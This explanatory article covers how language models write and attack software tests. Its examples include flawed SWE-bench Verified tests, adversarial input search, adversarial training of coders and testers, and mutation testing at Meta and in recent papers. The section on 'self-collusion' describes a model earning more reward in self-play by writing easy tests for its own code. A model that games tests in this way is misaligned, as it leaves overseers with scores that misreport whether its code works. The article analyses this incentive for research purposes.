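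Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $5.56 per report and, by extrapolation, $9.93 per valid bug. The cost per valid bug in this experiment may be higher, because they sampled only from the top 80% of reports by an earlier score. If none of the other 20% were valid, each valid bug would cost about $12.40, not counting the time people spend reading reports.

### When people write the tests

Tests written by human developers can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from the SWE-bench collection of GitHub issues, and its tests come from the pull requests that resolved those issues. OpenAI released it in 2024 after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove the unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second check, in which at least six engineers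 examined each of 138 problems. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one particular solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer created as part of the fix but the problem description never mentions. A working solution that uses another name fails before the tests start. This is a milder version of the tester's mistake with `split_bill`, since the human developer treated a detail of the code as part of the specification.

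In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One pull request fixed three issues in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three, but the problem description mentions only one. The equivalent for `split_bill` would be a hidden test that requires a particular error for zero diners.

The 59.4% rate of flawed problems applies to the 138 that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench Verified, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Even a very good model will keep failing a test that rejects correct solutions, so this selection picks out flawed problems along with difficult ones. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500, so at least that share of the whole set is flawed. More of the other 362 may be flawed too, but tests that reject correct solutions are probably less common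 among them.

The selection also hides the opposite flaw, tests that are too lenient. If a test accepts wrong solutions, a model will appear to solve the problem every time, so the problem will never enter the audit. The 59.4% is therefore good evidence about tests that reject correct code, but almost no evidence about tests that miss bugs.

The same selection effect can distort research on code review. Khullar and colleagues' self-attribution experiment also used SWE-bench issues that a model had failed to solve, so some of the patches that failed the tests may have been correct. A reviewer that rated those patches highly would have lost points for a correct judgment.

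OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too, after a review found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed.

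## Searching for inputs that make the code fail

A tester that can recognise a wrong output still has to find an input that produces one. For `split_bill` this is easy, because most totals don't divide evenly among three diners. Other faults appear on only one input in a million, and a tester that picks inputs at random will probably never find them.

### Why it helps to read the code

Suppose a randomly chosen input makes a program fail with probability p. All of k independent inputs miss the fault with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one of them finds it with probability

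1 − (1 − p)^k

With three diners, `split_bill` fails on two totals out of three, so the chance p that a random total triggers the fault is 2/3. Testing three random totals then has a 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%, chance of exposing it. When p is small, a 95% chance of exposing the fault takes roughly 3/p random inputs, which is about three million if p is one in a million.

Now suppose a programmer adds these lines to the repaired function while debugging and forgets to remove them:

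```python
if total_cents == 123_456:
    return [0] * n
```

If only one total triggers a fault, a tester that draws totals evenly from one cent to a million cents has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it with each input, while a tester that reads the code needs only one input. Real faults are seldom this easy to spot, but the conditions and size limits in a program still show where its behaviour changes, and inputs near those places are much more likely to trigger a fault than random ones.

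The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is a poor assumption for a model attacking many programs. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's success rate at exposing security faults in code GPT-5.4 had written was 20.17% with one attempt and 40.34% with a budget of 10 to 20. If every attempt had an independent 20.17% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 90% of the time.

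The shortfall could arise because some programs are harder to break than others. If each attempt had a 50% chance on 40% of the programs and no chance on the rest, one attempt would succeed 20% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed about 40% of the time. The real differences are probably more gradual, since the success rate rose slowly, to 26.89% with two to five attempts and 36.13% with five to ten. The success rate of a weaker attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, rose only from 14.29% with one attempt to 16.81% with 10 to 20.

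Advice on where to look can also make a model less successful. When GPT-5.4 had two to five attempts, telling it which type of weakness the code contained did not raise its success rate, and naming a wrong type lowered the rate from 26.89% to 16.81%.

### Inputs from the problem statement

The simplest method is to show the model the problem statement but not the program, and ask for inputs that might break a solution. For `split_bill`, the model might suggest a bill with more diners than cents. Since the inputs don't depend on a particular program, a team can reuse them on every solution to the same problem.

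*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind with 188 programming contest problems. On each attempt, the model receives only the problem statement and returns up to five inputs. An input is valid if several verified solutions agree on the output. The benchmark groups wrong programs by which tests they fail, giving 6,422 groups, or about 34 per problem. The score is the share of groups that the inputs expose across all attempts, so a second attempt raises it only by exposing groups that earlier inputs missed.

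Writing tests that cover many possible mistakes is a different task from finding an input that breaks one given program. The second task gives the tester a reason to read the code. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measures the two tasks separately, on 500 problems with 100,000 human-written solutions.

This seems to conflict with Konstantinou's finding that testers do better when they can't see faulty code. But seeing the code mainly made their expected outputs worse, so a system can avoid the problem by using the code only to choose the input and getting the expected output from another source.

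### Aiming at one program

In some programming contests, participants can "hack" a rival's solution by submitting an input that breaks it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automated this. The system takes a problem statement, a program to attack and a verified reference solution, and tries to find an input on which the program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds its time or memory limit. The reference solution, rather than the model, supplies the expected output.

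CodeHacker first prepares two helper programs, a validator that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules and a checker that decides whether an output is correct. The model tries to break both, for example by looking for an illegal input that the validator accepts or a correct output that the checker rejects, and then fixes the flaws it finds. Human experts had to help with these programs in fewer than 5% of cases.

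The attack begins with a component called the code analyst, which reads the program and tests its suspicions. It can run the program on a small input, or calculate whether an intermediate value will exceed the largest 64-bit integer. CodeHacker then builds inputs in three ways:

- It generates extreme inputs, such as the largest ones allowed.
- It has the model design an input for the flaw that the analyst suspects.
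- If the program compares data by hashes, short numbers computed from the data, it looks for different data with the same hash.

The model can write a program that prints the input, which lets it produce inputs too long to write out directly. If an attack fails, the model gets feedback and can revise the input within a five-turn limit.

A hack counts only if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the attacked program fails. Shi and colleagues tested the system on programs that had passed an existing set of tests but failed the official ones. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of them and GPT-5-Mini broke 51.40%. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.76% with its reasoning mode switched off.

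Adding the successful inputs to the existing tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 84.04% to 96.05% on problems that need a special checker, and from 85.72% to 96.31% on the others. The share of correct programs accepted barely changed. But the system designed its inputs to break wrong programs from the same collection, so the gain may be smaller on new programs.

Feedback contributed more than analysis. Removing the revision step lowered GPT-5-Mini's success rate from 51.40% to 46.60%, while removing the code analyst lowered it only to 49.86%. The smaller drop is weak evidence that reading the code doesn't help, since the model that generates inputs can presumably still read it. The hash attack applied to only about 0.4% of programs, but it broke all of those.

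*Solvita* (2026) describes a later system that uses the same three kinds of attack. The system also records which inputs and attack methods exposed a fault, so that it can reuse them on other problems.

### A solver and an attacker take turns

A model writing a program usually has no reference solution to check it against. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between candidate programs instead. Its system takes a problem statement and at most five public tests, and returns the candidate that best survives the system's attacks.

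The same model plays a solver, which writes programs, and an attacker, which writes inputs. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a tree of partial plans by extending branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. One cycle works as follows:

1. The solver extends a plan and writes a complete program. If the program passes the public tests and all the tests the attacker has added so far, it joins a pool of candidates.
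2. The attacker reads the pool, picks a testing strategy, and writes several inputs. It earns a reward if the candidates give different outputs for an input.
3. The model, now acting as an arbiter, reads the problem statement and the conflicting outputs. It chooses the correct output or discards the input as invalid or ambiguous.
4. The new test joins the collection, and the solver's search loses points on the plans that led to failing programs.

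With the two versions of `split_bill` in the pool, a total of 90 cents for three diners would earn the attacker nothing. With a total of 100, one version would return 33, 33, 33 and the other 34, 33, 33, and the arbiter could reject the first because it doesn't add up to 100. But if the pool also contained a correct program that returned 33, 33, 34, the arbiter would still choose a single answer, and one correct program would lose points.

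With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, AdverMCTS solved 49.67% of 300 problems from the APPS collection. The best competing search method solved 43.67%, and the model alone solved 25.67% in one attempt. On 300 problems from another collection, TACO, AdverMCTS solved 38% and the best competing method solved 35%. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, because AdverMCTS also beat a baseline search that ran twice as many rounds and used more tokens.

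Li and colleagues also tested whether reading the code helps. When they hid the candidate programs from the attacker, the share of problems solved fell from 49.7% to 46.0% on APPS and from 38.0% to 34.7% on TACO. These drops amount to only about 11 and 10 problems, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but both results favour letting the attacker read the code.

The attacker's tests caught 165 (56.7%) of the 291 wrong programs that had passed the public tests, but they also flagged 16.1% of the correct programs. Of all the programs they flagged, 78.95% were wrong. This precision depends on the share of wrong programs, which was about half here. If only 100 of 1,000 programs were wrong, then at the same rates the tests would flag about 57 wrong programs and 145 correct ones, for a precision of 28%.

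Much of the difficulty was in choosing the expected output. On TACO, the arbiter produced a valid test 79.88% of the time, compared with 37.88% for a majority vote among the candidates. On APPS, replacing the arbiter with a vote reduced the share of problems solved to 43.67%, the same as the best rival method. Neither approach can find a fault that every candidate shares, because the attacker gets no reward when all the programs give the same wrong answer.

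### Training a model to write tests that fail

The systems so far use existing models. Reinforcement learning can instead train a tester by scoring many of its attempts and making the kinds that score well more likely. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, gave a tester a problem and a faulty program, and had it write one input with its expected output. The reward combines three parts with equal weight:

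- The expected output is correct, which the training program checks by running a correct solution.
- The faulty program fails the test. This part counts only if the expected output is correct.
- The response follows the required format.

For the broken `split_bill`, a tester that submits (90, 3) and expects three shares of 30 earns the reward for correctness but not the one for the attack. If it submits (100, 3) and expects 34, 33 and 33, it earns both. If it expects 35, 33 and 32 instead, the program fails the test, but the tester earns neither reward because the expected shares are wrong.

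A fixed set of faulty programs becomes too easy as the tester improves. ATGen therefore asks GPT-4o-mini for more solutions to the same problem and keeps one that passes the tester's current test but fails the human-written tests. In the version that worked best for the larger tester, ATGen does this only after the tester has made the original program fail. GPT-4o-mini is not trained, so the faulty programs get harder only through this selection.

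Li and colleagues mainly measured the attack rate, the share of tests that have a correct expected output and make the faulty program fail. On 911 faulty programs, the 7-billion-parameter tester reached 36.99%, compared with 14.37% for the same model before training, 16.24% for an earlier trained tester called UTGen, and 23.38% for GPT-4-turbo. Reinforcement learning without the harder programs reached 34.02%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the harder programs, the adversarial part of the training, raised the rate by about three points, or 27 programs.

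The success rate was hard to raise because the tester often chose an input that triggered the fault but expected the wrong output. When Li and colleagues rewarded it for fault-triggering inputs even if the expected output was wrong, 62.56% of its inputs triggered the fault, but only 30.07% of its complete tests were successful attacks. When they rewarded only complete, correct attacks, the figures were 47.53% and 29.74%. Inputs that expose faults are often unusual cases whose correct outputs are hard to work out. A team that can check outputs with a property or a trusted second program could use more of those inputs, so it might do better to train the tester mainly to choose inputs.

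### Training the coder and the tester against each other

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the opponent as well. They started a coder and a tester from the same saved copy of a model and trained both on 9,688 difficult programming problems. For each problem, the coder wrote eight solutions, and the tester read each solution and wrote eight sets of five tests for it. The researchers used a reference solution to correct wrong expected outputs, so that a good input could still test the coder even when the tester got the expected output wrong.

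The coder's reward is the share of tests it passes. The tester's reward is

0.5 × validity + 0.5 × attack

Validity is the share of tests that run, don't repeat another test, and have the right expected output. For a problem with no recorded earlier failures, attack is one minus the coder's pass rate. If all five tests are valid and the coder passes them all, validity is 1, attack is 0, and the reward is 0.5. If one of the five has a wrong expected output, and the coder fails three of the five after that output is corrected, validity is 0.8, attack is 0.6, and the reward is 0.7.

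Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that the coder has failed. Once a problem has entries there, the coder's reward averages its pass rates on old and new tests, which discourages it from reintroducing old bugs. The attack part becomes

0.5 × (pass rate on old tests − pass rate on new tests + 1)

so the tester earns more if its new tests are harder than the old ones.

In one example, the coder had to write a program that finds all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. After finding a set, the program moved inward from both ends of the sorted list without skipping repeated numbers. It passed the tests supplied with the problem. It also passed the untrained tester's list of four zeros, because after one step too few numbers were left for a second match. After training, the tester tried −2 followed by four ones, which made the program report −2, 1, 1 twice.

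Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with two alternatives: training on the supplied tests, and self-play, where one model writes both the code and the tests. The table shows each method's average score, in percent, on three coding benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Supplied tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
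| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every model size, but its lead at 7 billion parameters was only about a third of a point. The comparison with human work is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues call the supplied tests human-annotated, but the title of the paper that introduced the dataset describes it as synthetic.

Code-A1's trained testers also performed about as well as those trained by self-play. At 7 billion parameters, Code-A1's tester wrote correct expected outputs more often (37.15% against 35.13%), but its mutation score was lower (53.14% against 55.57%). The better evidence that attacking specific programs helps comes from hiding the code from Code-A1's tester during training. At the smallest model size, this reduced the coder's average score from 56.95% to 55.00%.

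### When one model profits from easy tests

In self-play, the same model writes both the code and the tests, and it loses points when its code fails. If it can see the code, it can pick inputs that the code is sure to handle. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion.

A model that receives the combined reward for coding and testing can earn more by writing easy tests. Suppose all the tests are valid, there are no old tests, and the code passes a share x of them. The coder earns x and the tester earns 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − x), for a total of 1 + 0.5x. Easy tests that the code always passes, such as splitting a 90-cent bill among three diners, earn the model 1.5, while hard tests that the code passes 40% of the time earn it only 1.2.

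Using separate models removes this incentive because the tester gets none of the coder's reward, so Code-A1 can show the tester the code. The self-play version uses one model but hides the code when that model writes tests. The model then can't choose inputs to suit a particular program, but it could still write generally easy tests, and it can't target a specific fault. In both versions, the reference solution prevents a cruder kind of collusion, in which the tester gives 33, 33, 33 as the expected output because the code returns it.

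The severity of the problem depends on how training assigns rewards. A single model would gain much less from writing easy tests if training compared each set of tests only with other sets and ignored the coder's score. Wang and colleagues base their case for self-collusion on incentives. They don't report an experiment in which one model writes tests with its own code in view, so they haven't measured the damage.

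### How often models can break a wrong program

REFUTE, a benchmark from early 2025, gives a model an incorrect solution to a coding problem and asks for a valid input that exposes the mistake, whereas coding tests usually ask for a correct solution. In one example, a program has to pack a bag to maximise the total value of the items inside, and it always takes the item with the most value per kilogram. It fails when the bag holds 9 kg and the choices are one 7 kg item worth $8 and three 3 kg items worth $3 each. The program takes the $8 item and has no room for another, but the three lighter items would fit exactly and are worth $9 in total. To find this input, a model has to understand why the program's method usually works and where it fails.

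*VIBEPASS* (2026) compares two situations. In one, the model is told that the program has a bug and must write a test that exposes it. In the other, it must first decide whether there is a bug, and it succeeds only if it both detects the bug and exposes it. The benchmark also records how often each model can write a correct solution itself.

| Model | Writes a correct solution | Exposes the bug when told there is one | Recognises and exposes the bug unaided |
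|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 48.7% | 52.0% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4% | 60.7% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.2's score fell by only three points when it wasn't told about the bug, while GPT-5 nano succeeded about two thirds less often. A small model may therefore be good at reproducing reported bugs but bad at finding unreported ones. GPT-5 mini exposed bugs more often than it wrote correct solutions, so a model may be able to break programs for problems it can't reliably solve. Even GPT-5.2 failed to expose nearly a third of the bugs it had been told about.

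### How far this carries beyond contest problems

Contest problems are unusually convenient for this research because they specify exactly which inputs are legal and come with correct solutions and many wrong ones. CodeHacker relies on a reference solution for every attack, and ATGen and Code-A1 rely on one for every reward. A trained tester can work without a reference, but then nothing corrects its expected outputs, and ATGen's best tester got about a quarter of them wrong.

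Two validity checks suggest that having a reference helps. Shi and colleagues had experts inspect 600 of CodeHacker's inputs, and all were valid and exposed real failures. When Maaz and colleagues' agent had to infer what ordinary Python packages should do, only 56% of its sampled reports were valid. The tasks and models also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a reference, but a reference would remove most of the agent's extra difficulty.

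Ordinary programs also have more complicated inputs. A fault may depend on the contents of a database, or on two requests arriving in a particular order. Wang and colleagues worked only with single Python functions and simple assertions, and they list stateful interactions among the cases their method excludes. The search formula still holds if an "input" includes the stored data and the order of events, but p may be far smaller, and the tester may need to read several parts of the system to raise it.

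Reading the code helps least when the programmer left something out, as with many of the bugs in Caridad's study. If a payment page should let users add a tip and doesn't, no branch or calculation in the code points to the omission, so a tester has to start from the specification to find it.

The results apply best when a team already has something like a reference solution. If a programmer rewrites a function to make it faster, a tester can check the new version against the old one on every input where the behaviour should stay the same. The tester can read both versions and look for inputs on which they differ, which is close to what CodeHacker does. For a new function such as `split_bill`, the tester can instead check a property that the output should have.

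## Measuring tests with deliberately planted bugs

When a tester finds no failure, the code may be sound, or the tests may be too weak to expose its faults. Many teams judge their tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear sign of weak tests, since a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs. But a test can also run a line without checking what the line did, so high coverage is weaker evidence that the tests are good.

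The repaired `split_bill` has only two lines in its body:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, n):
    share, extra = divmod(total_cents, n)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (n - extra)
```

Any successful call runs both. A test that calls `split_bill(90, 3)` and ignores the result therefore reaches 100% coverage, but it would pass even if the function returned the wrong amount.

Even a test that compares the result with an expected value may be unable to fail. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a test from an air traffic control simulator. The test measures the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path an aircraft flies while it waits, and allows a deviation of 6% from the expected width. One mutant lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% narrower. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width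 with the simulator's turn-radius function, at the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected width from the published flight procedure instead, the tests detected 8 more of that module's 46 mutants, with no new assertions. The numbers come from one system, whose developer also wrote the tests, but any tester that takes expected values from the code being tested can make this mistake.

### Four mutants of the restaurant bill

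Mutation testing measures whether tests check the behavior of the code they run. A tool or a model creates many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one planted fault, and runs the tests on them. If a test passes on the original and fails on a mutant, it "kills" the mutant. A mutant that no test kills "survives" and identifies a specific change to the program that the tests would not detect.

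The table shows what four mutants of `split_bill` return for two bills.

| Change to the last line | Shares for (90, 3) | Shares for (100, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 30, 30 | 34, 33, 33 |
| `[share]` becomes `[share + 1]` | 31, 31, 31 | 34, 34, 34 |
| `n - extra` becomes `n + extra` | 30, 30, 30 | 34, 33, 33, 33, 33 |
| `share + 1` becomes `share + 2` | 30, 30, 30 | 35, 33, 33 |
| The larger shares come last | 30, 30, 30 | 33, 33, 34 |

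Suppose a tester's first suite, or set of tests, contains only the bill (90, 3). It kills the first mutant but misses the next two. This bill leaves no cents over, so `extra` is zero. Adding `extra` therefore gives the same result as subtracting it, and the list of larger shares is empty whatever size the program would make them.

The survivors can now guide the search for a better test:

1. A tester writes a first suite.
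2. A tool or model plants the mutants.
3. The tests run on every mutant, which gives a list of survivors.
4. A model reads the survivors and writes new tests to kill them. A new test counts only if it passes on the original program.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no more mutants die.

Both survivors differ from the original only when there are cents left over, so the test needs a total that doesn't divide evenly by three. The model might choose (100, 3) and check that there are three shares, which add up to 100 and differ by at most one cent. That test kills the first three mutants.

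Somewhat like the pointed questions in Vagabond Research's experiment, a planted bug that the tests miss directs the model to a particular way the program could be wrong, and nobody has to suspect a real bug first. But it shows only that the tests don't detect that particular change, and the program may already be wrong in some other way.

The loop treats the original program as correct. Suppose a team runs it on the first, broken version of `split_bill`, which rounds every share. A test that expects 33, 33, 33 for (100, 3) passes on that version and kills a mutant that adds a cent to each share, so the loop keeps it. A test that requires the shares to add up to 100 fails on the original, so the loop discards it. The suite could reach a perfect mutation score with tests that require the buggy output. A team that uses the loop to look for existing faults should check each test that fails on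 the original against the specification before discarding it.

### Mutants that no test should kill

The fourth mutant in the table puts the larger shares last, which the specification allows. Only a test that requires the exact list 34, 33, 33 can kill it, and a model that has to kill every surviving mutant will probably write that test. The model should be allowed to leave a mutant alive if it doesn't violate the specification.

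Other mutants, called equivalent mutants, return the same output as the original for every input. *Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a function that returns `a` if `a < b` and otherwise returns `b`. Changing `<` to `<=` matters only when the two numbers are equal, and then the function returns the same number either way. No general procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant.

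Equivalent mutants, which no test can kill, make up a growing share of the survivors as the tests improve. Suppose 4 of 100 mutants are equivalent. If the first suite kills 60, they are 4 of the 40 survivors, or 10%. If a later suite kills 90, they are 4 of 10, or 40%. This is why the loop should stop when no more mutants die, even though some are left. The later suite's score of 90% also understates its performance, since it killed 90 of the 96 mutants that any test could have killed.

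*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a way to sort survivors automatically. A model writes mutants aimed at weaknesses in an existing suite, and the survivors are run against a much stronger suite for the same problem. Any that fail the stronger suite are real faults that the first suite did not detect. The rest may be equivalent to the original code, or they may be faults that neither suite detects. The method is useful for research on benchmark problems, but a team with only one suite has no stronger one to run the survivors against.

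### From student programs to Meta's apps

*Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) describes MuTAP, an early version of the loop with language models, built around Codex and Llama 2. A rule-based tool plants the mutants, and the model receives one surviving mutant at a time because a test written for one sometimes kills others.

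The researchers generated tests from correct solutions to five programming assignments, then ran them on 1,710 faulty programs that students had submitted. In the best setup, Llama 2's tests detected 88.4% of the faulty programs before the researchers showed the model any planted bugs its tests had missed, and 94.9% afterwards. Pynguin, a tool that searches for high-coverage tests without a language model, detected 67.5%.

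MuTAP also corrects expected outputs by running the program and copying the result, which is safe only when the program is a correct reference solution.

Meta used mutants on a much larger scale to protect its apps against privacy faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, ACH, which starts from a description of a past fault. A model plants a similar fault in a class (a unit of code), and ACH keeps the mutant only if it passes all existing tests. With a second prompt, the same model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original class. With a third, it writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

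In the last two months of 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 Android classes. The system produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, kept the 4,660 it judged not equivalent to the original code, and wrote 571 tests that killed mutants. Nearly half of these tests (277) added no line coverage. A team that kept only tests that add coverage would have discarded them, although each detects a fault that no earlier test did.

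Engineers on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 73%. The Messenger team accepted about 90% and the WhatsApp team about 55%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, the engineers considered 36% possibly or definitely relevant, so they accepted many for other reasons, such as covering an awkward special case. These figures don't show how many bugs the tests found. Every test had to pass on the existing code, so the tests were meant to catch future mistakes.

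Foster and colleagues also examined 381 of ACH's mutants by hand and found that 137, or 36%, were equivalent. In 93 of the 381, the model had added only a comment describing a bug, such as "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". Such comments can mislead a model that judges equivalence. At first, ACH's check identified 47% of the equivalent mutants and was right about 79% of the mutants it labelled equivalent. After a simple program removed added comments and discarded identical copies, these figures rose to 96% and 95%.

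### Two agents with opposite goals

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which one agent writes tests and another writes mutants meant to survive them. Unlike the model that plants faults in ACH, the second agent responds to the new tests, targeting lines that no test runs and lines where earlier mutants survived. The agents take turns, and the tester always goes last so that it can respond to the final set of mutants. Code-A1 also sets two models against each other, but it trains them, while AdverTest uses existing models without further training.

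Chang and colleagues tried AdverTest on 200 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in open-source Java projects. With DeepSeek V3.2, AdverTest's tests ran 62% of the lines and detected 67% of the bugs. EvoSuite's tests ran 69% of the lines but detected only 44% of the bugs. HITS, the best of the other systems that use a language model, detected 61%.

They then changed one part of AdverTest at a time, using a weaker model and 50 of the bugs.

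| Version of AdverTest | Bugs detected out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 27 |
| Mutants from a rule-based tool | 23 |
| Tester knows that mutants survived, but not which | 20 |
| Tester sees uncovered lines and no mutants | 17 |
| First suite only | 13 |

Showing the tester which mutants (planted bugs) its tests had failed to catch helped more than showing it which lines they had not run. It is less certain that model-written mutants work better than rule-based ones, because the difference was only four bugs.

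Every system in this comparison wrote its tests from the fixed version of the program, and the researchers used the faulty version only to score the tests. The 67% is therefore how often the tests would catch an old bug if somebody reintroduced it. A team that has just received new code from an author model has no fixed version to write tests from, so the results don't show how well AdverTest would do on that code.

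### How much the loop adds

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) measured how many more mutants (planted bugs) a test suite kills after a critic model adds tests to it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first suite for a Python module, and a rule-based tool planted the mutants. The critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's similarly priced GPT-5.6 Terra, then received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them. New tests had to pass twice on the original code. The process repeated until two rounds had produced no kills or four rounds had been run in total. Running the tests, rather than a model's judgment, determined whether a mutant was killed.

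Experiment 1 covered five modules, but one of the runs never produced a valid result, leaving four modules to compare. They had 303 mutants that the starting tests hadn't killed. A single suite from Claude killed 192 of them. The loop with Claude as critic killed the same 192 and 105 more, for a total of 297.

This comparison is flawed because each arm began with its own newly written first suite. Claude's first suites vary widely. On one module, repeated attempts killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants. If the loop started from a better suite, some of the 105 kills were due to luck.

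Experiment 2 removed that difference. Otterson had Claude write an initial test suite, froze it, and let both critics continue from the same tests and the same surviving bugs. He did this five times for each of four modules.

| Module | Survivors killed with Claude as critic | Lead of GPT-5.6 Terra, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 50% | 44.0 |
| idna | 99% | 1.1 |
| packaging | 77% | 19.5 |
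| rag-guard | 87% | 6.7 |
| Average | 78% | 17.8 |

The 95% interval for the 78% average runs from 59.2% to 93.5%. The loop could only add tests, so it could not have done worse than the first suite. The size of the gain is more informative, and it varied widely. On graph-guard, Claude killed 5 of the 10 surviving mutants in all five attempts, while on idna it killed nearly all the survivors. The kill rates are minimums because Otterson did not remove equivalent mutants.

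GPT's average lead of 17.8 points has an interval of 3.9 to 34.7. Its runs cost $2.01 in total. Claude's cost $11.14, 5.5 times as much, mainly because Claude wrote 6.7 times as much text. But one of the 20 comparisons accounted for 39 of GPT's 66 extra kills. In that comparison, Claude's first reply had a formatting error and its second reached the limit on output length, so neither counted. Without that comparison, GPT's lead falls to 12.9 points. On graph-guard, GPT was ahead even when Otterson's program accepted all of Claude's replies, so output failures don't explain the whole difference.

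GPT may have done better because its mistakes differ from Claude's, a possibility raised by the research on correlated errors, or because it is the better critic for these modules. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. That would require GPT to write initial test suites too, with both models then trying to improve them.

### A false result from an output limit

Otterson's first analysis of Experiment 1 had shown a much larger advantage for GPT. GPT had killed 217 mutants that Claude missed, and Claude had killed none that GPT missed. If either critic were equally likely to be the one that killed each of those mutants, the probability of a result this lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)²¹⁷, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

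The cause was a 16,000-token limit on Claude's replies that did not apply to GPT's. Claude wrote longer test files, and the limit cut some of them off. The program that ran the experiment rejected these files and recorded zero kills, with notes that did not indicate the real reason.

On the packaging module, both of Claude's replies as critic had stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens. With a higher limit, Claude killed 32 more mutants and matched GPT at 68 of 69. The other 185 mutants in GPT's lead came from the module that Otterson later had to drop. In the corrected data, the critics' results differed on only 5 mutants, all killed by GPT. The p-value was now 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, above the 0.05 threshold Otterson had set in advance.

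The original p-value was also misleading because it was calculated as if the 217 mutants were independent pieces of evidence. They were not independent, since a single cut-off reply could make Claude miss dozens of them.

None of the automatic checks caught the problem, because the program hadn't crashed or reported an error. An adversarial reviewer of the finished analysis exposed it by asking why those rounds had failed. A different model later reviewed the manuscript and found the flaw in the first suites, and Otterson designed Experiment 2 in response. These examples show that a skeptical reader can find problems after every check has passed, but they don't show how reliable such reviews are, since Otterson doesn't count their false alarms and nobody knows what they missed.

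The study is a single-author preprint that an AI assistant drafted from the experiment's records. Otterson says every number was checked against those records. He published the plan for Experiment 2 before running it, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Two of the four modules in Experiment 2 come from his own projects, so the 78% may not hold for other code. The higher limit still cut off three of Claude's replies in Experiment 2, but this time the program detected and recorded the cutoffs.

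### How well planted bugs stand in for real ones

Catching planted bugs is useful only if the same tests also catch real ones. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will also detect most complicated ones.

In an early study, Andrews (2005) found that mutants from a rule-based tool resembled real faults, while faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024) revisited a 2014 study of 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for code coverage.

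But some mutants resemble real faults much more closely than others. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 rule-based mutants with 144 real faults. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, meaning that mostly the same tests detect both. About 51% of the faults had at least one such mutant. So a few mutants can stand in for a real bug, but a score that counts every mutant equally is based mostly on poor imitations.

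*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and Fraser, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google. Developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests, and fewer of their mutants survived over time. The paper also examined past high-priority bugs and concluded that mutation testing would have reported surviving mutants in the changes that introduced them. This evidence is more practical than a correlation, though developers would still have had to notice the mutants and write the right tests.

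Language models might produce more realistic faults than fixed rules do, so *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) evaluates mutants by how closely they couple with real bugs. This is a better standard than how many survive, because a mutant can survive when it is subtle, behaves the same as the original code, or changes something no user would care about.

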